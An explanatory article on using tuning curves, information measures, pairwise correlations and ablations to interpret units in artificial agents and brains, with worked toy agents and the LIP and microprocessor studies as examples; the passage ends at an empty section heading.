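# Tuning curves and pairwise correlations as evidence for neural representations in artificial agents

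## What tuning curves and pairwise correlations measure in an agent

A tuning curve plots a neuron's average activity against some quantity in the world, such as the angle of an edge in view or the animal's position in a room. Neuroscientists have described single neurons this way for more than half a century. Many neurons in the primary visual cortex respond most strongly to edges at one angle, and place cells, which O'Keefe and Dostrovsky discovered in the hippocampus in 1971, fire when the animal is in one part of its surroundings. For groups of neurons, neuroscientists use the pairwise correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely the activities of two neurons rise and fall together.

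Researchers now use tuning curves and pairwise correlations to study artificial neural networks, including those that control artificial agents. Suppose a unit in such a network is active only when the agent is in one corner of a simulated room. That the unit is a place cell, that it represents the corner, and that the agent uses it to navigate are separate claims, and a recording of activity is much better evidence for some of them than for others. In an artificial network, an experimenter can investigate how large this difference is by removing the unit and observing what the agent then does.

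### Agents, units and activations

An artificial agent is a program that receives observations from an environment, usually a simulated one, and chooses actions in response. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. The network is made up of units. At each time step, a unit multiplies each input by a number, the weight of that connection, then adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function to produce its activation. Training changes the weights so that the agent's actions earn more reward. In a recurrent network, some of a unit's inputs are activations from the previous time step, so its activation can depend on events far in the past. The readout is the later part of the network, which turns activations into an action or some other output.

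Lin, Huang and Richards (2023), in *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents*, built agents of this kind with 128 recurrent units. In one task, an agent received two stimuli in sequence and had to indicate which lasted longer. An episode is one run through such a task, from the first observation to the final response. At every step, the network produced a policy, which gives a probability for each available action, and an estimate of the reward still to come. An experimenter can record all 128 activations at every step without affecting the network. Each activation is a number that can be plotted directly, whereas a biological neuron emits spikes, which the experimenter has to count over a period of time to get a firing rate.

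### From activations to a tuning curve

Experimenters first freeze the weights, because a network that keeps learning changes during the recording, and an average over the whole recording would describe neither the initial nor the final network. Lin and colleagues trained their agents until they answered more than 90 per cent of trials correctly, stopped all learning, and then recorded the recurrent units for 5,000 episodes. A unit's activation at any moment depends on everything the agent has observed and done so far, so only an average over many varied histories isolates the part that varies with the chosen variable.

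A tuning curve shows a unit's average activation in each bin of a variable's range. To compute it, the experimenter records each unit's activation and the variable, such as position, at every time step. The experimenter then divides the variable's range into bins, such as squares on a floor or short intervals in a waiting period, and averages the unit's activation over the time steps in each bin. If the activations were summed instead, a unit with constant activity would appear most active in the place the agent visits most. *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity* uses the same method for mice running along a track with 24 bins of 4 centimetres each, dividing the number of spikes in each bin by the time the mouse spent there.

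Even a unit unrelated to position will have an uneven tuning curve in a finite recording, so the experimenter needs to estimate how strong the tuning would appear by chance. In *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Deciphering the Hippocampal Code*, Skaggs, McNaughton and colleagues shifted a neuron's spikes by a random amount of time relative to the record of the rat's position and recomputed the tuning strength, repeating this 100 times. They accepted the neuron as place-dependent if its real tuning strength was more than 2.29 standard deviations above the mean of the shifted values. If those values are normally distributed, an unrelated neuron would pass this threshold about 1% of the time.

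Shifting the activations relative to position breaks the link between the two but preserves how the activations change over time. Activations and position often both change slowly, and two slowly changing sequences appear related by chance much more often than two sequences of independent numbers. Scrambling individual time steps would remove the slowness and set the chance level too low, so untuned units would pass the test. *Organizing space through saccades and fixations between primate posterior parietal cortex and hippocampus* deals with the same problem by cutting the recording into five-second chunks and shifting them at random 999 times.

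A unit is tuned if its curve varies more than the chance level. Lin and colleagues also required a unit to respond reliably from trial to trial, because a smooth average can hide large differences between episodes.

### One number for a whole curve

A tuning curve has as many values as there are bins. To sort hundreds of units, researchers want a single number for selectivity, that is, for how strongly a unit prefers some values of the variable to others. Skaggs and colleagues supplied one that many later studies have taken over:

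I = Σᵢ pᵢ (rᵢ / r) log₂(rᵢ / r)

Here pᵢ is the share of time the animal or agent spends in bin i, rᵢ is the mean activity in that bin, and r is the overall mean activity. The result is in bits, where one bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

If an agent visits four position bins equally often and a unit's activities in them are 4, 0, 0 and 0, the unit's mean activity is 1. The first bin contributes ¼ × 4 × log₂ 4 = 2 bits and the silent bins contribute nothing, so the unit scores 2 bits. Skaggs and colleagues give the same example with a rat on a circular platform. If a neuron fires only when the rat is in the south-west quarter, someone who cannot see the rat but hears a spike learns the answers to two yes-or-no questions about its location. A unit that is equally active in every bin scores 0. With M equally visited bins,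 the maximum score is log₂ M, which a unit reaches when it is active in only one bin.

The formula comes from treating the neuron as a communication channel whose input is location and whose output is spikes. In a very short time Δt the neuron fires at most once, with probability rᵢΔt when the rat is in bin i and rΔt overall. The mutual information between location and firing is the average drop in uncertainty about one from learning the other, and it is the sum of a spike term and a silence term. The spike term is Δt Σᵢ pᵢ rᵢ log₂(rᵢ / r). To a close approximation, the silence term is proportional to Δt Σᵢ pᵢ (r − rᵢ), which is zero because r is the average of the rᵢ. Dividing the spike term by Δt gives bits per second, and dividing that by r gives bits per spike, the form above.

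The derivation shows that the score of 2 describes only the moments when the unit is active. Two bits are enough to pick out one position from four, so the score could be misread as meaning that the unit always identifies the position. In the example, the unit is silent most of the time, and its silence only rules out one position. Averaged over all time steps, its activity conveys 0.81 bits about position.

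When researchers apply the formula to artificial units, which do not spike, it becomes an index of how concentrated the activity is. The index does not depend on the scale of the activations, so activities of 0.04, 0, 0 and 0 also score 2 bits. But adding a constant changes the score a great deal. Adding 1 to each of the activities 4, 0, 0 and 0 gives 5, 1, 1 and 1, which score only 0.45 bits, even though the next layer of a network could cancel the extra 1 with a constant of its own and compute exactly what it did before. Many recurrent units also take negative values, for which the logarithm may not exist. Researchers have to shift or clip such activations first, and the choice of shift partly determines which units come out as selective.

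Short recordings inflate the index because chance bumps count as information. The primate study corrects for this by subtracting the mean score of its 999 shifted copies. An agent can run as many episodes as the compute budget allows, which removes most of the problem. However, a well-trained agent may keep to a few efficient routes and leave parts of the floor almost unvisited.

Skaggs and colleagues point out that the formula also works for variables other than position, and they applied it to several variables for one hippocampal neuron. The neuron conveyed 1.82 bits per spike about the rat's location, 0.37 about its head direction and 0.02 about its running speed. Location and head direction together gave 1.92 bits, hardly more than location alone, so Skaggs and colleagues concluded that the cell had no detectable directionality. A cell tuned only to location would still appear weakly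 tuned to head direction if the rat tended to face one way in the part of the enclosure where the cell fires.

Pohl, Walker and colleagues, in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, use apples to illustrate how a response to one variable can be mistaken for a response to another that is correlated with it. If an experimenter looks for a neural response to ripeness using a variety whose ripe apples tend to be red, a response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. Adding apples that are green even when ripe separates the two variables. Designers of simulated environments can separate variables at will, as long as they have thought of the variable that needs separating.

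### Correlations between pairs of units

The pairwise correlation of two units is the product of their deviations from their own means, averaged over all time steps and divided by the product of their standard deviations. A value of 1 means that the two activities rise and fall in strict proportion, and a value of −1 means that one falls in strict proportion as the other rises. Correlation measures only linear relationships. If one unit is active at both ends of a corridor and quiet in the middle, while another grows steadily more active along the corridor, their correlation can be zero even though the second unit's activity determines the first's.

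Neuroscientists divide the correlation between two units into signal correlation and noise correlation, according to its source. Signal correlation is the correlation between the two tuning curves, and it is high when the units prefer the same values of the variable. Noise correlation is the correlation that remains after subtracting from each unit's activity the value its tuning curve gives for the current bin. In a brain, the remaining activity includes real randomness, such as irregular firing. An artificial network may have no such randomness and compute the same activations every time it is given the same weights, starting state and inputs, yet its units can still show strong noise correlations.

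For example, suppose an agent moves between the left and right ends of a corridor, carrying a key half of the time at each end. The experimenter bins activity by position without considering the key. Unit A's activity is 2 on the left and 0 on the right, unit B's is 0 on the left and 2 on the right, and both increase by 1 when the agent has the key.

| Position | Key | Unit A | Unit B | A minus its tuning curve | B minus its tuning curve |
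|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | No | 2 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Left | Yes | 3 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Right | No | 0 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Right | Yes | 1 | 3 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The tuning curve of A is 2.5 on the left and 0.5 on the right, and that of B is the reverse, so the signal correlation is −1. What remains after subtracting the tuning curves is perfectly correlated, so the noise correlation is +1. The plain correlation of the two activities is −0.6. The "noise" in this example is not random. It comes entirely from the key, and it disappears when the experimenter bins by both position and key.

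Real agents have many such left-out variables, including speed, recent actions, the time since the last reward and the exact position within a wide bin. A recurrent unit's activity can also depend on the whole history of the episode. A noise correlation in a deterministic network therefore shows that two units share a dependence on something other than the chosen variable, but not that one drives the other, since a common input would have the same effect. In a brain, random variation shared by similarly tuned neurons can limit how accurately a later area can read the stimulus from them, because averaging over the neurons does not remove it. In an agent, the shared variation may instead be information that the readout needs, such as whether the agent has the key.

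### Encoded, used, and to what end

Tuning curves and pairwise correlations describe how a unit's activity varies with a variable or with the activity of other units. They don't show whether the agent's behaviour depends on that relation, or what the unit contributes to the behaviour. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use the history of neuroscience to argue that interpretability researchers should distinguish these three questions and gather separate evidence for each.

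The first question is whether the variable is encoded. Pohl and colleagues divide this into measurable properties. A response is sensitive to a variable if an observer could infer the variable from the response, and specific to it if the variable accounts for most of the response's variation. It is invariant to other variables if they make no difference once the first is fixed. Sensitivity is the mutual information between the variable and the response divided by the variable's entropy (the total uncertainty about it, in bits), and specificity is the same mutual information divided by the response's entropy. The unit that is active at one position out of four has a specificity of 1, because position completely determines its activity, but a sensitivity of only 0.41, because its activity provides 0.81 of the 2 bits needed to identify the position. Tuning curves mainly provide evidence about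 specificity. Because each curve describes a single unit, they can also miss what a group encodes jointly. Hu and colleagues recount that researchers could still recover task variables from the neural population in the prefrontal cortex after excluding every individually selective neuron.

A system may encode a variable without using it. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, in *Representation with a capital 'R'*, write "Representation" with a capital letter for information that a system uses and with a small letter for information that it merely encodes. In their example, an experimenter can tell from activity in the face-selective part of human visual cortex whether a person is looking at a house or a chair. If the brain does not use that activity to recognise houses and chairs, it is a representation of them only in the lower-case sense.

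Pohl and colleagues write that "use implies causality", and recording alone cannot fully establish causes. In the apple experiment, activity might spread from the neurons involved in the decision to a neighbouring area that plays no part in it. That area would then carry information about ripeness, and its activity would correlate with whether the person eats the apple. To rule this out, experimenters have to change the activity while keeping the stimulus and task the same. In a well-known experiment, researchers stimulated neurons in a monkey's visual cortex that preferred one direction of motion, and the monkey's reports of what it saw shifted towards that direction.

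The usual intervention on artificial units is ablation, which means removing a unit's activity. Its two forms, lesion and silencing, can give sharply different results. In a lesion, the experimenter holds the unit at zero or at its average value and lets the change affect the rest of the network. In silencing, the experimenter removes the unit's activity but holds all other units at the activity recorded from the intact network, which removes only the unit's direct contribution to the readout.

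Consider a unit A whose only connection leads to a unit B, which drives the readout. A lesion of A removes its input to B and may change the agent's action, while silencing A changes nothing because B keeps its recorded activity. The reverse happens when a second unit becomes more active whenever the first becomes less active. Silencing the first unit then shows that it contributes a lot to the readout, but a lesion shows almost no contribution because the second unit compensates. The replacement value also matters. If a unit's activity is normally around 0.8, setting it to zero gives the network an unfamiliar input, which may itself cause part of the damage.

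Fields use these terms differently. What a biologist calls silencing a brain region for a minute is a lesion in the sense above, because the rest of the brain is free to react. Hu and colleagues cite experiments on zebra finches that show how much this reaction can obscure. Briefly switching off a song region disrupts singing at once, but if the region is permanently destroyed, the song recovers after a while. The sudden loss disrupts downstream circuits that can work without the region once they have had time to adjust. Similarly, when researchers ablate an attention head in a language model, a component that passes information between positions in a text, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input.

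An effect on behaviour therefore shows that a unit matters under that particular intervention, but it doesn't establish the unit's causal role, which is what it contributes to the computation behind the behaviour. Suppose that lesioning units tuned to elapsed time makes an agent worse at judging durations. The agent might use those units to measure time, or the units might sustain recurrent activity that it needs for every kind of judgement. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the proposed operation in advance and deriving what an intervention should change, in which direction, and what should stay the same. If the agent uses the units to measure time, pushing their activity towards the pattern they show later should make it overestimate durations and leave its other abilities unchanged. In the monkey experiment, the reports likewise moved in the direction that the neurons' tuning predicted,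 which is stronger evidence than a general loss of accuracy would have been.

### Why researchers borrow the methods

Despite these limits, tuning curves and correlations are popular among people who study artificial networks, partly because these networks are so accessible. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, list the advantages over studying brains. Researchers can measure every unit at once in response to any stimulus, read every connection, and know the entire training history. They can also routinely make precise ablations, whereas removing single chosen neurons from a living brain was barely feasible at the time. Lin and colleagues turned to artificial agents for this reason. Animal studies had not settled whether neurons tuned to elapsed time help an animal keep time, and answering that question would have required highly targeted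 lesions.

The methods also take little work. The experimenter can reuse one long recording for any variable they think of later, and the calculations are averages and products. A laptop can correlate all 8,128 pairs in a network of 128 units almost instantly. Neither method requires a theory of the circuit, so an experimenter who knows nothing about how the units connect can still produce a labelled map of them within a day. This is a real advantage with a network that no one designed by hand. Working without a theory also explains the methods' main weakness, since the labels can only come from the variables that the experimenter chose to try.

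Finally, researchers can apply the same analysis to brains and machines. Pedamonti, Mohinta and colleagues (2025), in *Hippocampus supports multi-task reinforcement learning under partial observability*, trained agents on a simulated version of a maze in which rats had to follow either a self-centred or a world-centred rule for turning. They then compared the activity of the agents' units with recordings from the rats' hippocampus. The activity was similar when agents saw only part of the maze at a time, but not when they had a full view. Such comparisons can suggest which conditions produce a pattern of activity in an animal, which is hard to learn by recording from the animal alone.

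Tuning curves and pairwise correlations do not establish whether units with similar activity have similar functions in the network. Prince and colleagues took one layer of an image-recognition network and fitted two statistical models that used its units to predict the response of a face-selective region in one person's brain. The models weighted the units differently but predicted new brain responses about equally well. Prince and colleagues then lesioned the 1 per cent of units that each model relied on most and measured how much recognition suffered across 1,000 image categories. The two patterns of damage correlated at only 0.149. For one model, the worst-affected categories included several whose pictures contain faces, such as trombones shown with their players. For the other, they included container ships. The comparison covers only one brain region in one person, so it cannot show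 how common such differences are, but it shows that two sets of units can predict brain responses about equally well and differ widely in how lesioning them affects recognition.

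## A three-unit agent whose best-tuned unit has no effect

In a trained network, nobody knows in advance which units produce the behaviour, so it is hard to tell when a tuning curve is misleading. The agent below avoids this problem because it has only three units and its mechanism is known. It is also simple enough that every average and correlation can be calculated exactly by hand.

### The agent and its recordings

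The agent stands in the middle of a corridor and has to walk to a goal at one end. Let x be the side the goal is on, +1 for right and −1 for left. Let n be a distractor, such as the side where a lamp is shining. x and n are independent, and each is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The three units are h1 = x, h2 = x + n and h3 = n. The readout computes y = h2 − h3, and the agent walks right if y is positive and left if y is negative. The distractor cancels, so y always equals x and the agent always reaches the goal.

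| Goal x | Distractor n | h1 | h2 | h3 | y = h2 − h3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Averaging activity by goal side gives the same tuning curve for h1 and h2, +1 when the goal is on the right and −1 when it is on the left. The curve for h3 is flat at 0. Finer measures rank h1 above h2, because h1 always has the same value for a given goal side, whereas h2 is 0 half of the time. h1 carries the full 1 bit of information about the goal's side, h2 carries half a bit, and h3 carries none.

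The correlation is 0.71 between h1 and h2, 0.71 between h2 and h3, and 0 between h1 and h3. Unit h1 correlates perfectly with the direction the agent walks, h2 correlates with it at 0.71, and h3 does not correlate with it. This ranking matches the one from the tuning curves. On this evidence, an experimenter would probably label h1 the goal unit and ignore h3.

### Removing the units one at a time

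No unit in this agent feeds another, so lesioning a unit has the same effect as silencing it. Each unit's mean activity is 0, so replacing its activity with zero is the same as replacing it with the mean.

Without h1, the agent still always walks to the goal, because the readout does not use h1. Without h3, the readout computes x + n. This has the correct sign when the lamp and the goal are on the same side. When they are on opposite sides, it is 0 and the agent picks a side at random, so overall it is right 75% of the time. Without h2, the readout computes −n, so the agent walks away from the lamp wherever the goal is and is right 50% of the time, which is chance.

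| Unit | Average, goal right | Average, goal left | Information about the goal | Correct choices without the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | +1 | −1 | 1 bit | 100% |
| h2 | +1 | −1 | 0.5 bits | 50% |
| h3 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits | 75% |

Even a more careful analysis of the same recordings could not have revealed that the untuned unit has an effect and the perfectly tuned one does not. Suppose a second agent has the same three units but a readout that uses only h1. Its activations and actions match the first agent's in every situation, so all its tuning curves and correlations do too. Yet removing h1 reduces this agent to chance, and removing h2 or h3 has no effect. To tell the two agents apart, the experimenter has to inspect the readout's weights or intervene.

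Units like the first agent's h1 could plausibly arise in training. Some reinforcement-learning agents use their estimate of future reward only for learning. A unit that feeds only this estimate could be perfectly tuned to the goal and still have no effect on a fully trained agent's choices. The example proves that such a case is possible, but not how often trained networks resemble it.

### Why an untuned unit can matter

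Unit h3 is useful because it carries a clean copy of the distractor that contaminates h2. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, use the term suppressor for a variable that improves a prediction without being predictive itself. In their medical example, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally varies with age, so a model that knows a patient's age can subtract the blood pressure expected at that age and predict the disease better from what remains.

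They also point out that changing the distractor itself can leave a model's output unchanged. In the corridor, moving the lamp to the other side changes both h2 and h3, but their effects on y cancel, so y stays the same. Removing h3 breaks this cancellation. The intact agent is therefore insensitive to the lamp, even though it depends on h3, which encodes only the lamp.

The arithmetic comes from brain imaging. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes two measurement channels. The first contains a signal plus a distractor, such as the heartbeat, and the second contains only the distractor. The best linear classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, giving both weights of equal size. A researcher who took a large weight as evidence of the signal would wrongly conclude that the second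 channel contains it. In another example, the first channel alone correlates with the correct label at 0.83 and the second at 0.04. The best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, and the classifier's output correlates with the label at 0.92.

Haufe and colleagues distinguish two descriptions of such data. An activation pattern gives how strongly a signal appears in each channel, and an extraction filter gives the weights that recover the signal from the channels. For a single output, the pattern is proportional to each channel's covariance with that output. The corridor agent's filter is (0, 1, −1), and its units' covariances with y are (1, 1, 0), which matches their tuning curves. The second agent has the same covariances, but its filter is (1, 0, 0). Because h2 always equals h1 + h3, infinitely many filters lead to the same pattern, so we cannot tell from the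 tuning curves which one the agent uses.

The difference is large even when the data are less tidy. Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 data sets with 64 channels, in which a signal and a stronger distractor overlapped in one corner of a grid. The classifiers consistently put large weights on a corner that contained only the distractor. The correlation between their weights and the true layout of the signal was between 0.44 and 0.76, and it rose to between 0.96 and 0.99 after the researchers converted the weights into patterns.

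Haufe and colleagues therefore recommend interpreting patterns in brain imaging, and they suggest that in extreme cases interpretable methods could even show a surgeon where to cut without damaging a function. That advice does not apply to the corridor agent, whose pattern wrongly marks h3 as safe to remove. In their heartbeat example, the experimenter's classifier is outside the brain, so the brain does not need the heartbeat channel to work. The corridor agent's readout is part of the agent and depends on h3, so the agent needs h3 to work.

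### Correlation without connection

No two units in the corridor agent are connected. h1 and h2 correlate because both receive x, and h2 and h3 correlate because both receive n. This is known as the common-input problem in inferring connections from activity. A usual remedy is partial correlation, which measures the correlation left between two units after subtracting from each the part predictable from a third. If a third neuron drives two others in a simple linear circuit, partial correlation correctly removes the correlation between them.

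In the corridor agent, partial correlation makes the error worse. It gives +1 for h1 and h2, +1 for h2 and h3, and −1 for h1 and h3, even though h1 and h3 are independent. The −1 arises because h2 is the sum of the other two, so if h2 is 0, h1 and h3 must have opposite signs. An experimenter who trusted these numbers would infer a strong connection between each pair of units, when no units are connected.

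More data and better algorithms do not necessarily solve the problem in larger networks. *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks* (Das and Fiete, 2020) tested inference methods on simulated circuits with known connections. Even sophisticated methods with unlimited data from every neuron were biased towards inferring connections between neurons that were highly correlated but unconnected. The bias appeared whenever the statistical model behind the method did not match the network's actual dynamics, a mismatch that Das and Fiete consider inevitable outside simulations.

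*Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (Fadelli, 2020) describes simulations of neurons arranged in a ring, each with the same profile of connections to the others. The researchers kept this architecture and varied the strength of all the recurrent connections. With weak connections the network behaved like a sensory circuit, and with strong ones like a memory circuit. In the memory circuit, patterns of activity emerged, and the methods for inferring connectivity found connections that did not exist. Recurrent agents that have to remember something may well have similarly strong connections.

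Das and Fiete propose an intervention to remedy misleading correlations. They suggest using a simple suppressive input to push the circuit far from its usual state before inferring its connections. With enough data of this kind, they write, a simple correlational method could do much better than a sophisticated method applied to ordinary activity.

An experimenter can read an artificial agent's connections directly instead of inferring them from correlations. But researchers also use correlations to group units that seem to work together, and these groups can mislead. Grouping by correlation would put h1 and h2 in the same cluster, although only h2 contributes to the agent's choices.

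### A dependence that no pair shows

Correlations can also miss a relationship altogether. Suppose an arrow points right or left (h1 = +1 or −1), and a rule tells the agent to follow the arrow or do the opposite (h2 = +1 or −1). The arrow and the rule are independent, and each takes its two values equally often. A third unit, h3 = h1 × h2, gives the side of the goal.

All three pairwise correlations are 0, as they would be for three separate coin tosses, but any two of the units determine the third, and only four of the eight combinations occur. The dependence appears only in a statistic that involves all three units, such as the average of their product, which is 1 here and 0 for the coins.

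Tuning curves don't reveal it either. If the experimenter bins activity by goal side, h1 and h2 both have flat curves and individually carry no information about the goal side, although together they fully determine it. Binning by both goal side and rule would reveal the relationship, but the experimenter would first have to think of the rule. Searching blindly takes a lot of computation, since a network of 128 units has 42 times as many triples as pairs, and larger groups are more numerous still. A system can also be strongly coordinated even when correlations between pairs are weak, as in a microprocessor.

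### Two copies of one unit

Removing units one at a time gave the right answer for the corridor agent, but it can fail when units are redundant. Suppose an agent has two units, h1 = x and h2 = x, where x is 1 or −1, and acts on the sign of h1 + h2. Removing either unit shrinks the sum from 2 to 1 or from −2 to −1 but keeps its sign, so the agent is still always right. If both are removed, it is right only half of the time. Testing each unit separately would suggest that neither has a role, because the agent's action depends only on the sign of the sum, not its size.

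Measuring y before the threshold distinguishes these copies from the unused h1 in the corridor, because removing a copy halves y, while removing h1 leaves it unchanged. Removing units in combination also distinguishes them. When one copy is already missing, removing the other lowers the share of correct choices by 50 percentage points. In the corridor agent, removing h1 and h3 together leaves 75% correct choices, the same as removing h3 alone. An experimenter could test every pair in a network of 128 units, but not every subset.

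The brain also shows signs of redundancy. *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity* (2025) fitted a statistical model to recordings that included a population of hippocampal cells, then removed neurons from the model. Each remaining neuron kept nearly the same output after losing the vast majority of its inputs. Because the network was inferred from activity, this is only indirect evidence about the real circuit.

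### Decision-related neurons in monkey area LIP

In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) found a mismatch between how neural activity correlated with decisions and how it affected them in two rhesus monkeys. The monkeys watched a patch of moving elements for about a second, then looked at one of two targets to report the direction of motion. The researchers recorded from the middle temporal area (MT), which responds to visual motion, and from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP). Activity in LIP rose or fell gradually during the motion, and did so faster when the motion was stronger, as expected if the neurons were adding up evidence for a decision.

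Katz and colleagues measured the link between neurons' responses and the monkeys' decisions using choice probability. This is the probability that, with identical stimuli, a neuron's response on a trial with one choice exceeds its response on a trial with the other. A value of 0.5 means no relation, and 1 means the response perfectly predicts the choice. The average was 0.70 in LIP and 0.54 in MT.

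They then temporarily inactivated part of MT or LIP by injecting muscimol, a drug that stops neurons from firing, at sites where they had found the most neurons with the typical responses. They used nearby electrodes to confirm that the neurons had gone silent. In six sessions with MT inactivated, the monkeys' sensitivity to motion direction fell by 68.5%. In 21 sessions with LIP inactivated, it fell by 3.7%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.16).

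The injections in LIP did affect other behaviour. When the monkeys were free to choose between two remembered targets, they chose the target on the side opposite the injection about 9% less often, and their eye movements to that side became less accurate. This makes it unlikely that the drug had failed to work. Katz and colleagues concluded that the decision signals in LIP do not appear critical for computing these decisions, and may instead reflect feedback from elsewhere or the monkeys' extensive training.

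LIP resembles the unused h1 because its activity closely followed the choice and inactivating it had no measurable effect on the decision. MT is a less exact match for h3, because MT neurons were clearly tuned to the motion that the monkeys had to judge. LIP might also resemble one of two redundant copies. Katz and colleagues looked for compensation within and across sessions and found no sign of it. In six further sessions they placed both targets on the side served by the inactivated LIP, to limit help from the other hemisphere, and again saw no clear effect. They still accept that other regions might do the same work in parallel, which would make LIP unnecessary in this task.

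Later experiments support that possibility. *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* tested four monkeys on judgements of motion direction or of the order in which two targets appeared. It reports that inactivating parietal cortex did impair decisions, and that compensation followed on two time scales. If so, the lack of an effect in the earlier sessions is weak evidence that LIP has no role, because averaging over a session can hide a deficit that fades during it.

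## A microprocessor analysed as if it were a brain

A microprocessor does real work with thousands of parts, and the engineers who build it fully understand how it works. The corridor agent's mechanism is also known, but it has only three units. Area LIP has a great many neurons, but researchers still dispute its mechanism. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They simulated it running three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated the games as three behaviours of one animal.

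### Why a machine with a known mechanism tests the methods

Jonas's project page, *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, describes a circular problem. Neuroscientists cannot tell whether an analysis is useful until they have the right data, and they cannot tell whether the data are useful until they have an analysis that works. Anyone can look up the right answer for a processor, but not for a brain, so a wrong or empty result on a processor counts against the method.

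A group called Visual6502 photographed the chip's silicon under a microscope and reconstructed all 3,510 transistors and their connections. The resulting simulation is accurate enough to run the games and gives the state of every transistor at every moment, so if an analysis of the chip fails, missing data cannot be the reason.

Jonas and Kording based their standard for understanding a processor on what an electrical engineering student learns. The processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out by moving or combining numbers held in small stores called registers. An arithmetic unit combines the numbers using adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. This standard is demanding because a tuning curve could correctly identify what one transistor responds to and still leave nearly all of this unexplained. Results that point to a wrong answer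 are therefore more damaging than results that are only incomplete.

### Transistors tuned to brightness

Each transistor in this chip is a switch, and Jonas and Kording counted each change from off to on as a "spike". The resulting records looked much like those of neurons. For each pixel the system drew, they recorded its luminance (brightness) and counted each transistor's spikes over the preceding 100 time steps. They then averaged each transistor's counts for each luminance value. They used only Space Invaders for this because it covered the luminance values most evenly, though even that game uses only a few colours.

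A few transistors were strongly tuned. Some had a curve with a single peak, like a neuron in visual cortex that responds most to edges at one angle, and others had more complicated curves. Jonas and Kording show five of these transistors, and they know from the chip's design that none is directly related to the luminance of the pixel about to appear. They suggest that the tuning probably comes from differences between stages of the game. For example, if the processor clears its memory while the screen is dark, the transistors that clear it will appear tuned to darkness.

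The experiment made this kind of error likely. The processor only booted the games, because the simulation was too slow for longer runs and nobody had yet reconstructed the joystick hardware. A deterministic processor that starts in the same state and receives no input repeats the same run exactly, so each game supplied a single history in which brightness could not be separated from stage. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, could average over 5,000 varied episodes of their agents. Jonas and Kording also sorted the curves by eye and describe no comparison with a chance level. When a recording contains only a few long stages, shifting the spikes in time will often produce strong tuning too, so the shift test that Skaggs and colleagues used might have rejected some of the five. Jonas and Kording's result shows that a convincing tuning curve can belong to a part with no direct role in determining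 the variable, but it is weak evidence about how many such curves would pass a stricter test on a longer recording.

Luminance may also have been a poor choice of variable. The processor works on instructions and bytes, so a transistor that stores one bit of a register would be perfectly tuned to that bit and correctly labelled by it. Jonas and Kording also compared the activity of the whole population, summarised as six time courses, with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two of the time courses followed phases of the clock, which synchronises the chip's operations, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These matches are correct, but Jonas and Kording consider them a minor insight into how the processor handles information.

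But only someone who already understood the chip could have drawn up that list of 25 signals. An experimenter with only the screen to go by might well have tried luminance. Jonas and Kording concede that a better theory would have helped most, since someone who knows that processors contain adders can look for them.

### What correlated transistors do to each other

To measure correlations, Jonas and Kording recorded 64 transistors, picked at random from those with close to the average spike rate, during the first 100 milliseconds of Space Invaders. The transistors did not switch independently, although the correlations between most pairs were so weak or close to zero that they suggested independence. When the researchers shuffled the transistors' labels, the number that switched on together changed greatly, which should not happen if transistors are independent.

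Pairwise correlations can miss a dependence entirely, as with the arrow and the rule, but weak correlations can also add up. If 64 transistors switch equally often and every pair correlates at only 0.05, the number switching on together varies with about four times the variance expected if they were independent. Neuroscientists have also found weak pairwise correlations alongside strong joint activity in real neurons, and often hope to use this pattern to learn how neurons interact. Jonas and Kording point out that the processor produces remarkably similar statistics from very simple interactions.

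Jonas and Kording also tried Granger causality, which tests whether the past of one signal improves predictions of another. Applied to the average activity of five regions of the chip, it correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, a register that holds the results of arithmetic. When the chip ran the game Pitfall, however, the method did not detect the accumulator's influence on the registers.

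Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, later tested how well ordinary correlation picks out causal pairs of transistors in the same simulated chip. To find these pairs, they excluded transistors with duplicate activity, then perturbed each remaining one and recorded which others changed within half a clock cycle. In one stretch of the recording, only about 300 of 36,000 pairs were causal. For Donkey Kong, a causal pair had a stronger correlation than a non-causal pair 87% of the time on average.

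Correlation is a real clue to what affects what on this chip, but causal pairs are so rare that most strongly correlated pairs are still not causal. Suppose a method ranks a causal pair above a non-causal one 98% of the time, the best score correlation reached for this game. Among 36,000 pairs of which 300 are causal, an average causal pair would still have about 700 non-causal pairs ranked above it. Wang and Kording therefore also report a measure that falls when non-causal pairs rank near the top. A perfect method scores 1, and random guessing scores roughly the share of pairs that are causal, which is below 0.01 in this example. Correlation averaged 0.13, and Granger causality did no better.

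Wang and Kording got much better results by training a neural network on pairs of transistors whose causal relation they had established by perturbation. The network averaged 0.48 on transistors outside its training data, and about the same on the other two games without further training. The activity contained usable information about causes, but the network needed the results of many interventions to learn to extract it.

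### A transistor for Donkey Kong

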